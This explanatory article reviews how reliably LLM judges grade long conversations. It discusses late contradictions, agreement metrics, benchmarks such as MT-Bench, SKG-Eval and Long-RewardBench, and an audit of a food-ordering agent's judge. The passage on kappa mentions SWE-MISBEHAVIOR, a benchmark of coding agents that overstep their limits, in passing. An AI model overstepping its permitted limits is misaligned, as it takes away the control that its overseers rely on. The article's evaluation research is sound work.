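# How well LLM judges grade long conversations: late contradictions, semantic drift and fluency bias

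## What must a judge do to grade a long conversation?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare the outputs of a language model. Given instructions and the text to grade, the judge returns a number, a label or a preference, usually with a short explanation. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe LLM judging as the dominant way to evaluate language models and point to hundreds of documented deployments. Developers use judges to score training data, decide whether to release a model and rank checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), as Tang, Liu and colleagues note in *RankJudge* (2026).

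The main reason to use an LLM judge is that the alternatives are worse for open-ended text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for developers, compares code, human and model graders. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it rejects valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Models handle free-form answers and scale well, but their verdicts vary from run to run and developers need to calibrate them against people. Model graders suit conversations particularly well because a support conversation can go right in many ways, and developers also want to grade how the exchange was conducted.

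### Kinds of judge

A pointwise judge gives one item an absolute score. A pairwise judge compares two items and names the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and described the trade-off. The number of pairings grows quickly as models are added. Comparing 6 models with one another takes 15 pairings per question, and comparing 20 takes 190. Absolute scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

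Pairwise judges also have position bias, which means they tend to prefer an item because of its place in the prompt. To control for this, Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same item won both times. Re-running the judge in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found that two widely deployed judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but still had marked position bias.

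*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which pairwise judging consistently came closer to human opinion than pointwise judging, but that advantage may not hold for long inputs. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of modest size on recorded conversations between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long and rated by the speakers themselves. When one conversation in a pair was clearly successful and the other clearly unsuccessful, the best pointwise judge picked the right one 94% of the time and the best pairwise judge 91%. Always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, no judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61% of the time. Two of the models, when comparing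 conversations directly, chose the first one about 90% of the time. The conversations were between people and the ratings covered things like enjoyment, so the results provide little evidence about contradictions. They do suggest that findings about pairwise judging of short answers need retesting on whole conversations.

The developer must also choose which unit to grade. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and a session is a whole conversation, graded as one item. A judge can score each turn or give the session a single score. Developers can also compute a session score from turn scores, but the result depends on how they combine them. If eleven replies earn 9 out of 10 and the twelfth earns 2, the plain mean is 8.4, which looks like a good session. Shil and Samui (2026) argue in *SKG-Eval* that plain averaging is too lenient on sessions that get worse, and they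 give later turns more weight. In a holistic judgment, the judge reads the conversation and gives one overall verdict, without listing and checking individual claims.

The judge's input matters more than the unit it grades. A turn-only judge receives only the current prompt and reply, while a history-aware judge also receives the earlier turns. Shil and Samui tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both kinds of judge. They first asked it to rate the response from 1 to 5 given the prompt, then repeated the request with the full preceding conversation included. However capable the model, a turn-only judge cannot find a conflict between turn 12 and turn 2 because it never receives both turns. A history-aware judge has the text it needs, though it may still miss the conflict.

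### MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues trace the method to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues, and most later claims that judges match people rely on that work in some way. Its test set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better.

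GPT-4, the strongest judge at the time, agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes with ties excluded, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4, so its higher agreement doesn't by itself show that it judges better than a person. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so human agreement on that question is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. Zheng and colleagues point this out and give a ceiling of 90%, the rate at which individual raters matched the majority vote on the first turn.

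In the same work, the researchers first had GPT-4 judge second replies with the two turns split into separate prompts. GPT-4 had trouble locating what each assistant had said before. In one case, the user had asked for ideas for turning famous paintings into activities for children, and then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A correctly planned its own second example, a Dalí painting. GPT-4 checked that plan against the second example in Assistant B's list, the *Mona Lisa*, and marked A down for not following it. Showing both complete conversations in a single prompt greatly reduced such mistakes.

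Even across two turns, the judge did better when it saw the complete conversation. But MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how well a judge catches a conflict between statements ten turns apart. MT-Bench's prompt for comparing conversations lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but not consistency with earlier turns.

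Many later tests have more turns but don't require much more memory. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reviewed them and called most of them episodic, meaning that each turn adds a subtask that relates to the earlier ones but can be graded in isolation. In the paper's simulations, a user revealed a task piece by piece, and 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction at the start. The models guessed at missing details early and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers.

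### A twelve-turn example

Suppose a user plans a retirement dinner with an assistant. In turn 1, the user expects 40 guests and asks that no dish contain nuts. In turn 2, the user describes the hall, and the assistant recommends a seated meal because the room is too narrow for a buffet. In turn 3, the assistant multiplies £30 a head by 40 guests and gets £1,200. Turns 4 to 11 cover invitations, parking, a speech, music, a gift, photographs, a plan for rain and a thank-you note. In turn 12, the user asks for a one-page plan to send to the caterer. The assistant writes a clear, well-organised page that includes a self-service buffet, which it says "suits the room well".

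This is a late contradiction, meaning a reply that conflicts with something the assistant said several turns earlier. The two statements are 10 turns apart.

A second conversation differs only in turn 7, where the user, instead of asking about music, reports that the hall has offered a larger room and asks to switch to a buffet. Turn 12 is word for word the same, but it is now correct because the buffet is an authorised revision, meaning a user-requested change to an earlier statement. A turn-only judge receives the same input from both conversations, so apart from random variation it must give them the same grade, which will be wrong for one of them.

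The buffet is a direct contradiction, since the room can't be both too narrow for one and well suited to one. Turn 12 could also contain other errors. If the page gave the catering total as £1,400, with no new guests or new price, that would be a changed number. An almond tart for dessert would be a forgotten instruction from turn 1. These are all cross-turn errors, which a reader can see only by comparing a reply with an earlier turn.

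Published lists of errors in long conversations differ slightly. Shil and Samui distinguish direct contradictions, substituted values, reversals (an early "increases" that becomes "decreases") and constraints dropped without mention. They also include topic drift, a form of semantic drift in which a conversation moves away from its topic, aim or role in steps that each look acceptable. Tang and colleagues define self-contradiction more narrowly, as a later turn that undercuts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing it. In their test conversations, the flawed turn must match the surrounding turns in tone and length. That seems the right choice for testing a judge, because a change of mind that the assistant announces is easy to spot without one.

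A judge can't simply collect the assistant's statements and look for clashes, partly because the user may have authorised a revision. Shil and Samui describe a user who is launching a coffee brand with a slogan about fuelling the day and then asks to change it to one about relaxing. The two slogans conflict, but the assistant is right to use the new one.

The user's words also matter because replies often make no sense without the question. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a collection of contradictions by Chinese chatbots, gives two examples. In one, a bot says that it loves rice and later answers "I dislike!" to a question about noodles. The two replies seem to conflict only if the judge can't see the second question. In the other, a bot answers "Dogs, cats" when asked which animals it likes, and later says that it dislikes cats but likes all other animals. Here the judge needs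 the first question to see that the replies conflict.

To grade turn 12 of the dinner plan, the judge has to find turn 2 among eleven earlier turns, although nothing in the final request refers to it. It has to connect guests serving themselves with a remark about a narrow room. Once it decides that the two can't both hold, it has to check whether a request in the turns between them justified the change. It then has to lower the score for the contradiction even though the page is otherwise good and fluency bias (higher scores for well-written text at equal consistency and correctness) would push the score back up. Twelve replies form 66 pairs that could conflict, and thirty replies form 435, nearly all of them harmless. A holistic judge may or may not do all this, and it leaves no record of which pairs it compared.

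A correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge did any of this, because a pairwise judge may have chosen the sound conversation over the flawed one for its layout. For this reason, Tang and colleagues give credit only when the judge correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, and the same judge can look excellent or useless depending on the measure they use.

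Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human rater give the same label. If they match on 8 sessions out of 10, it is 80%. The trouble is that two raters who never read anything would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a human and a judge each pass 80 sessions out of 100 and fail 20, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. If each had passed 50 and failed 50, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

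Norman and colleagues re-ran MT-Bench with 21 judges, including models from early 2026. Raw agreement with the human votes was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51, so the task was easier than the raw figure suggests. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but ties probably account for a good part of it, because the raw figure leaves out items that the human called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. With two evenly split labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The original MT-Bench figure with ties, 66% against a chance level of 33%, gives a kappa of about 0.49, in line with the new results.

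When the verdicts are scores, researchers compare orderings instead. Spearman's correlation compares the ranks that two raters give the same items. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's correlation takes the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. (A variant called tau-b allows for ties.) Both correlations run from −1 to 1. If people rank five sessions from A, the best, to E, the worst, and the judge's ranking differs only in swapping D and E, Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Kendall's is 0.8, because nine of the ten pairs keep their order and one flips. In the study by Züfle and colleagues, the highest Spearman correlation between any judge and the speakers' own ratings was 0.32.

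Rank correlations can hide a judge's failure to penalize a late contradiction. Suppose a judge ranks five sessions and puts the worst one, which contains the late contradiction, first, but orders the other four correctly. Spearman's correlation falls to 0 and Kendall's to 0.2. If the judge makes the same mistake with one session out of 100, Spearman's correlation is still 0.94.

Recall is the share of real errors that a judge flags, so a judge that flags 4 out of 5 faulty sessions has a recall of 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a judge flags as faulty, so a judge that flags 10 out of 95 sound sessions has a false alarm rate of about 11%. The table shows three imaginary judges grading 100 sessions, 5 of which contain an error.

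| Judge | Faulty sessions flagged (of 5) | Sound sessions flagged (of 95) | Agreement | Kappa | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Flags two sound sessions | 0 | 2 | 93% | −0.03 | 0% | 2% |
| Catches most errors | 4 | 10 | 89% | 0.38 | 80% | 11% |

The judge with the highest agreement has found nothing, whereas kappa ranks the useful judge first. But kappa is hard to interpret when one label dominates. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. Raw agreement on those two was high, but a few disagreements on the rare cases were enough to bring kappa down to about zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*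 (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa for the same reason.

How rare errors are depends on whether the judge grades single replies or whole conversations. Zheng and colleagues inspected 200 conversations for *CDCONV* and found roughly one contradiction per conversation of about 30 turns. A judge that passed everything would be right about 97% of the replies but wrong about a large share of the conversations. Current models probably contradict themselves less often than those 2022 chatbots, which makes it even easier for a judge to reach high agreement without catching any errors.

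Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a real choice of this sort between two judges in safety grading. Of 1,000 responses, 83 broke the rules. The first judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it missed 36 violations and the first missed only 20. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging recall with the share of acceptable responses that the judge correctly passed. On that measure the first judge scores higher, 0.81 to 0.75. The average weights the two rates equally, but a team with only one person to check every alarm might reasonably give more weight to avoiding false alarms. To make that decision, the team needs to know both rates, and percent agreement doesn't show them.

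## Does agreement with human raters fall as conversations get longer?

A conversation can be long in tokens, in turns, or in distance, which is the number of turns between two conflicting statements. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, about three quarters of an English word. The dinner conversation above has 12 turns and a conflict with a distance of 10, but it might contain only 2,000 tokens. A user who pastes in a 100-page contract and asks one question about it produces perhaps 60,000 tokens in a single turn, with no distance. Researchers use "long context" loosely enough that a finding about contracts can be mistaken for a finding about conversations, so it helps to consider turns, tokens and distance separately.

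### Two turns against several

Shil and Samui make the most direct comparison of short and long conversations. They built SKG-Eval, a grading method that records the claims in a conversation as a graph and checks new claims against it. They then compared SKG-Eval and five other evaluators with human raters. The short conversations came from MT-Bench, and the longer ones came from MultiChallenge, a 2025 benchmark of whether models keep track of instructions and details over several turns. Shil and Samui gave each model the same user messages, so each model produced its own full conversation. Where a benchmark had no human ratings, three people scored a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5, and their agreement had an average kappa of 0.71.

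Two of the five other evaluators are the turn-only and history-aware GPT-4o judges from the previous section. Like the turn-only judge, LLM-Eval and ECoh grade a reply against the current prompt alone. DeepEval is a software framework that Shil and Samui ran with GPT-4o. The table gives each evaluator's Spearman correlation with the human ratings.

| Evaluator | MT-Bench, turns | MT-Bench, sessions | MultiChallenge, turns | MultiChallenge, sessions |
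|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoh | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| LLM-Eval | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepEval with GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, turn-only | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, history-aware | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| SKG-Eval | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

When GPT-4o is given the earlier turns, its session-level correlation with human ratings rises from 0.57 to 0.66 on MT-Bench and from 0.49 to 0.61 on MultiChallenge. Every evaluator except SKG-Eval does worse on MultiChallenge than on MT-Bench, which is consistent with longer conversations being harder to grade.

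But the history-aware judge's correlation with human raters falls by only 0.05 between the two benchmarks, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Shil and Samui don't report how many conversations the raters scored, but the standard error of the difference between the two correlations would be about 0.09 with 100 sessions from each benchmark, and still about 0.05 with 300. The benchmarks also differ in more than length, since MultiChallenge's designers chose tasks that strong models fail. Those tasks could be harder to grade even if they took only two turns.

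The larger gap, between the GPT-4o judge at 0.61 and SKG-Eval at 0.74, partly reflects a difference between the raters' instructions and the judge's. The raters had to score each conversation as a whole, with emphasis on long-range consistency, the severity of contradictions and whether later replies respected earlier commitments. Three of their five criteria (local relevance, historical consistency and logical coherence) have the same names as the three scores that SKG-Eval combines. GPT-4o got a much shorter prompt that asked it to consider consistency along with relevance and factual accuracy. It might have agreed more closely with the raters if it had been given their instructions.

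It is also unclear what the session-level figures for GPT-4o measure. The history-aware prompt asks for a rating of the assistant's latest reply, so Shil and Samui must have combined those ratings into a session score, but they don't explain how. If they took a plain average, the 0.61 isn't based on holistic judgments. The method matters, because SKG-Eval's own correlation on MultiChallenge dropped from 0.74 to 0.70 when they replaced its extra weight on later turns with a plain average. The raters were instructed to score whole conversations, and Shil and Samui don't explain where the human ratings of single turns in the turn-level columns came from.

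The judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the prompt told it to reply with a single integer from 1 to 5 and no explanation. Both the coarse scale and the lack of reasoning can make a judge less accurate. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared newer judges on a range of benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to pick the correct answer from a pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 84% of the time without reasoning first and 93% with it. In another test, judges scored 16 answers to the same question. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the top score to between 10 and 15 of the 16 on average, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 put a correct answer first only 67% of the time, with ties split evenly. On a scale of 1 to 100, the same model did so 91% of the time. Those tasks were short and had nothing to remember, so the numbers don't carry over directly to long conversations. But they make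 it likely that GPT-4o could do better with a finer scale and a chance to reason, and that a current judge could do better still.

### The length curve

Comparing two benchmarks can't separate the effect of length from that of their other differences. Shil and Samui also sorted the MultiChallenge sessions into bins of 2–5, 6–10, 11–20, 21–30 and 31 or more turns, and computed the session-level correlation in each bin. They report that the other evaluators did worse in longer sessions while SKG-Eval stayed level. This would be the best available evidence that agreement falls with the number of turns.

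MultiChallenge doesn't contain conversations that long. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) lists it at 273 conversations with an average length of 5 turns, and none in the published set goes beyond 10. Shil and Samui may have counted each message as a turn, but that would raise the maximum only to 20 and still leave the last two bins empty. Running the same user messages through new models doesn't add turns either. Shil and Samui may have extended the conversations, but they describe no such step, and their text gives neither the correlations nor the number of sessions in each bin. Until they explain where the long sessions came from, the right-hand side of the curve is weak evidence.

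Such a curve would need careful reading even with sound data, because a correlation depends on how much the sessions differ in quality. Suppose a judge's scores differ from the true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of half a point, whatever the length. If quality has a standard deviation of one point among short sessions, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between score and quality is 0.89. If it has a standard deviation of half a point among long sessions, the correlation is 0.71, even though the judge is just as accurate.

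Human ratings may also get noisier as conversations get longer, because people get tired and forget what they read twenty turns ago. That noise would lower the correlation. To attribute a drop to the judge, researchers would need to show that agreement among the human raters does not fall at the same lengths.

### Ratings of individual replies

One way around these problems is to have people rate single replies at known positions in a conversation, then check whether the judge agrees with them less at later positions. Subasic and colleagues collected a dataset, UPHELD, that nearly suits this test. Professional scriptwriters wrote its conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. At each point in a conversation, the researchers withheld the next scripted message and had language models write a replacement. Five annotators then rated how closely each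 replacement matched the script in content and in style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue. The annotations include more than 150,000 labels on 800 conversations.

LLM judges predicted the labels poorly. On content, the best judge prompt, a yes/no question, reached a correlation of 0.40 with the annotators, and a prompt for a score from 1 to 5 reached 0.26. Similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) reached 0.58 and takes much less computation. The yes/no judge's correlation was only 0.23 when the prompt also requested an explanation, but the explanation may not be the cause, because the two prompts used different questions. One was about whether the reply has the same information as the script, and the other was about whether it seems natural and human. For the 1-to-5 judge, whose question stayed nearly the same, the correlation was 0.28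 with an explanation and 0.26 without.

UPHELD doesn't yet show whether agreement falls as conversations get longer, because Subasic and colleagues don't break the correlations down by turn. The labels are public, so someone else could. The judges in these tests compared a reply with the scripted reply, not with what the assistant had said earlier. The conversations are also fairly short. They average 11.3 turns, but Subasic and colleagues count every message as a turn, so this corresponds to 5.6 exchanges between user and assistant. The history that annotators read before rating a reply averaged 560 characters, or about 100 words.

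The judges agreed with human raters less often when the raters disagreed with each other. When all five annotators chose the same rating, the yes/no judge matched it 93% of the time and the 1-to-5 judge 63% of the time. When the most common rating had only two votes out of five, the figures were about 76% and 34%. If people disagree more about late replies than early ones, which seems plausible, a judge's agreement with them will fall at late turns even if the judge reads the whole conversation equally well.

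*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* covers more turns. Its 38 participants rated pairs of replies at 23 successive points in a negotiation exercise. One reply in each pair came from the exercise's script and the other from a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on similar exercises. Each participant rated about half of the pairs, because pilot tests showed that rating all 23 in one sitting would be tiring. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the model's replies lost about 0.03 points per turn relative to the scripted ones, or roughly 0.6 points over the exercise.

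That is a fall in the quality of the replies, not in the quality of the judging. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, as the judge. Without rated examples in its prompt, its overall ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the participants' ratings of scripted replies, but almost exactly zero with their ratings of the model's replies. The second figure is more worrying because developers mostly use judges on model output. It is also imprecise, because if it is based on 23 replies, as the design suggests, the true correlation could be as high as 0.4. With six rated examples in the prompt, the correlation on the model's replies rose to 0.66, but the researchers drew the examples from the same conversation, which made the task easier than grading a new one.

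These correlations pool all the turns, so they don't show whether the judge did worse at turn 20 than at turn 3. The researchers also ran three further exercises of more than 30 turns each and found a similar relative decline in the model's replies, although it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Only the judge rated those exercises, so they can't show whether it still agreed with human raters after 30 turns.

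### Length in tokens

The evidence on tokens is better and includes much newer models, but it comes mostly from documents. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, a test for generative reward models. These are judges that give a written verdict, usually to help train another model. Each item has a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two to four responses. The tasks include answering questions about long texts, summarising them, citing them, and working with code and maths.

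A first experiment covered two of these tasks and used four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models chose between two responses, with 150 items in each length range. Most did well on contexts under 1,000 tokens, and one scored close to 100% on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on long-form reasoning.

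A score of zero can't come from guessing, so the judge either preferred the worse response every time or often failed to give a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found many unusable verdicts. On long inputs, the models often ignored the required answer format, and sometimes they explained why one response was better and then chose the other. In the full benchmark, Gemma-2-27B drops from 44% at 4,000 tokens to 14% at 8,000 and to zero from 16,000 on, because it can take in only about 8,000 tokens. A developer would notice failures like these at once, but would find it harder to catch a judge that overlooks a contradiction and returns a confident 5 out of 5. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

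The full benchmark also makes the collapse at 4,000 tokens look less general. On its wider range of pairs, Llama-3.3-70B gets 75% at 4,000 tokens and 37% at 128,000, but two other models improve with length. Qwen2.5-72B rises from 61% at 4,000 tokens to 81% at 128,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58% to 81%. This is probably because the items in the longest group are easier for a judge that can process them at all, not because the models read better when they have 32 times as much text. If so, the benchmark compares different questions as well as different lengths.

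The labels are another weak point. Tang and colleagues ranked the responses with automatic metrics instead of human raters. They used metrics such as ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge is therefore marked wrong if it prefers an accurate summary in fresh wording to a clumsy one that copies the reference.

Tang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with training. To get reliable verdicts on very long contexts, they cut each context down to the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the responses from those alone. They then restored the discarded passages and trained smaller models to reach the same verdict from the full text. A second stage rewarded verdicts that agreed with their explanations. The whole process took at most 36 hours per model on eight graphics processors. Qwen3-8B improved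 from 25% to 87% at 128,000 tokens, but only from 48% to 52% at 8,000. Its score on a standard short-context test fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Such a large gain from fairly little training suggests that the model could already do much of the judging and mainly needed to learn to give a proper answer after a very long input.

In November 2026, Subramanian reran part of Long-RewardBench with current models, using 243 pairs with contexts from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. One of the judges, Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of text, did not accept 27 of the longest pairs. The table shows accuracy on the other 216, rounded to the nearest percent.

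| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 85% | 85% | 77% | 80% | 78% | 82% |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 80% | 71% | 65% | 73% | 67% | 72% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 73% | 76% | 75% | 59% | 56% | 71% |
| Kev-4B | 78% | 59% | 56% | 56% | 44% | 63% |
| *Number of items* | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 | 216 |

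GPT-5.6 stays near 81% with no clear downward trend, while Kev-4B starts close to that level and loses 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. So the drop below 50% at 4,000 tokens applied to certain open models on certain tasks, and it no longer describes the best judges. The 64,000-token column is unreliable because it has only nine items. GPT-5.6 got eight of them right without reasoning, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%.

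Refusals distort this comparison too, because Subramanian counted unanswered items as wrong. The model d1-ultra, which accepts only 32,000 tokens, scored 46% on all 243 pairs but 74% on the ones it answered. GPT-5.6's steady 81% may reflect the labels as much as the model's ability. If the automatic metrics ranked the wrong response first in 15% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 85% at every length.

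Ordinary conversations don't contain that much text. The replies that annotators rated in UPHELD averaged 245 characters. A conversation of 31 turns with messages of that size comes to about 15,000 characters, or fewer than 4,000 tokens, which would put it in the first column of the table. Even with replies of 500 tokens each, 31 turns would usually stay under 20,000 tokens. If GPT-5.6 does get worse at grading conversations of that length, the amount of text is probably not the reason.

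The tasks also differ in what guides the judge, so comparing them doesn't settle much. A judge checking an answer about a long document can use the question to decide what to look for, but a judge grading turn 12 of the dinner plan has no such guide.

### Distance

SKG-Probe provides the only data here with planted conflicts between turns. Shil and Samui wrote its six sessions to test SKG-Eval. Five contain an error at a later turn, and each error matches one of SKG-Eval's detectors. In one, "I own 3 dogs" becomes "I own 1 dog". In another, watering is said to increase soil moisture and later to decrease it. The sixth session contains an authorised revision, from tacos to salmon.

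Shil and Samui report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Evaluator | Changed number | Opposite claim | Semantic drift | Drift | Negation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, turn-only | 34% | 47% | 51% | 58% | 49% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o, history-aware | 47% | 59% | 64% | 70% | 62% | 60.4% |
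| SKG-Eval | 71% | 77% | 80% | 82% | 89% | 79.8% |

The history-aware judge beats the turn-only judge on every type of error and does worst on changed numbers. Both findings are plausible, but the percentages are puzzling because there is only one session for each type of error. If a session contains one error, a judge scores 0% for missing it and 100% for catching it, or 67% if it also raises one false alarm and 50% if it raises two. It cannot score 47% or 70%. The smallest counts that round to 70% are seven errors caught and six mistakes, so the scores in the table must come from more material than the six sessions, or be averages over repeated runs or several models.

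Shil and Samui describe neither. They did have six language models write their own replies to the probe's user messages, but those replies may not contain the planted error. They also report that SKG-Eval's lead on changed numbers and opposite claims is significant at p < 0.001, based on resampling the dialogues. With one dialogue per type, resampling would return the same dialogue every time.

It's also hard to know what counts as a good score. The turn-only judge gets 49% on negations although it never sees the statement that the reply negates, possibly because it flags many replies. If a third of the items contain an error, a judge that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 33% and an F1 of 50%. If half of them do, its F1 is 67%, which is higher than the history-aware judge's average. Shil and Samui don't report the share of faulty items or the cutoff at which they counted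 a GPT-4o rating as a flag.

At least one of the labels is also doubtful. The example of strong drift goes from "I wash dirty dishes" to "I sweep the kitchen floor". A person can do both, so a judge that doesn't flag the change is arguably correct.

The probe's main limitation is that it doesn't vary the distance between conflicting statements. Shil and Samui put the error at a later turn but don't compare conflicts two turns apart with conflicts ten turns apart. Long-RewardBench doesn't test the effect of distance either, because it groups items by total length and not by where the relevant passage is. To isolate distance, researchers would have to move the same two statements closer together or farther apart in a conversation of fixed length, and none of these studies did that.

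## How many contradictions and other cross-turn errors do judges catch?

To measure a judge's recall, researchers need to know which errors the conversations contain. They can have people read the transcripts and list the errors, or they can plant errors themselves. Readers find mistakes that a real product makes, but they miss some. Planting errors gives a nearly complete list, but only of mistakes that the researchers thought of. GPT-4o's average F1 of 60% on Shil and Samui's probe comes from planted errors, and six sessions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

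### GPT-4o against human judges

Shil and Samui also cite *Dialogue You Can Trust* (Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that LLM judges are poor at catching contradictions, especially reworded and numerical ones. The abstract says that GPT-4o struggles with self-contradiction, but the paper's results don't show this.

The study used 108 conversations between people and older chatbots from a public dataset in which two human judges had checked the chatbots' replies for seven kinds of error. GPT-4o then checked the same replies. The human judges were the most accurate at detecting self-contradiction, but their lead over GPT-4o was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did clearly worse than both. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate than the human judges at detecting incorrect facts and replies that ignored the user, although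 the abstract lists factual accuracy as one of GPT-4o's strengths.

The abstract's error probably comes from reading these scores as a description of how GPT-4o talks. The conclusion discusses how well GPT-4o generates "accurate and coherent responses", but chatbots such as BlenderBot 2, not GPT-4o, wrote the conversations in this experiment.

The near-tie isn't good evidence for GPT-4o either, because the scoring favored it. When the two human judges disagreed about a reply, Ebubechukwu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with whichever judge it matched, so it could not be marked wrong on that reply. If the human judges agree on 90 of 100 replies, their accuracy against each other is 90%. A model that contradicts them on 9 of those 90 is still marked correct on all 10 disputed replies, so it scores 91%.

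Ebubechukwu and colleagues also report accuracy instead of recall, and accuracy can hide missed errors when errors are rare. They don't separate reworded or numerical conflicts from other kinds. Their study therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that Shil and Samui cite it for. The model they tested is also now more than two years old.

### A food-ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the judge built into a deployed food-ordering agent with a full human review of the transcripts. The agent takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. A program that simulated customers produced the test conversations, called rounds, which each had five to nine user messages.

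An LLM judge marked each round pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate pass/fail check, called the gate, decided whether the round counted as a failure. For comparison, an analyst read all the messages and the agent's calls to other software, such as the cart. The analyst recorded a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred across rounds, types of customer request or languages.

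In one batch, the review found nine patterns, and the automated system had caught two of them, a recall of 22%. With only nine patterns, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 rounds, the review confirmed 23 distinct defects and seven more patterns, while the gate flagged no rounds. The 95% confidence interval for its recall on the 23 defects is 0% to 14%.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Judging by how the rounds are numbered, the first batch (166 to 196) is the start of the second (166 to 265). If the gate passed every round in the second batch, it can't have caught two patterns in the first. Those patterns more likely came from a separate log, which records a case whenever the judge fails a round on one of its three points. The 22% would then come from the judge's scores and the 0% from the gate.

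The patterns include many kinds of problems, some visible in a single reply, so neither figure measures recall for contradictions specifically. Zhang and colleagues do sort examples by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see, and rate how well the judge catches each kind.

| Defect | What a reader needs to see | How often the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up statistic | One turn | Medium |
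| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
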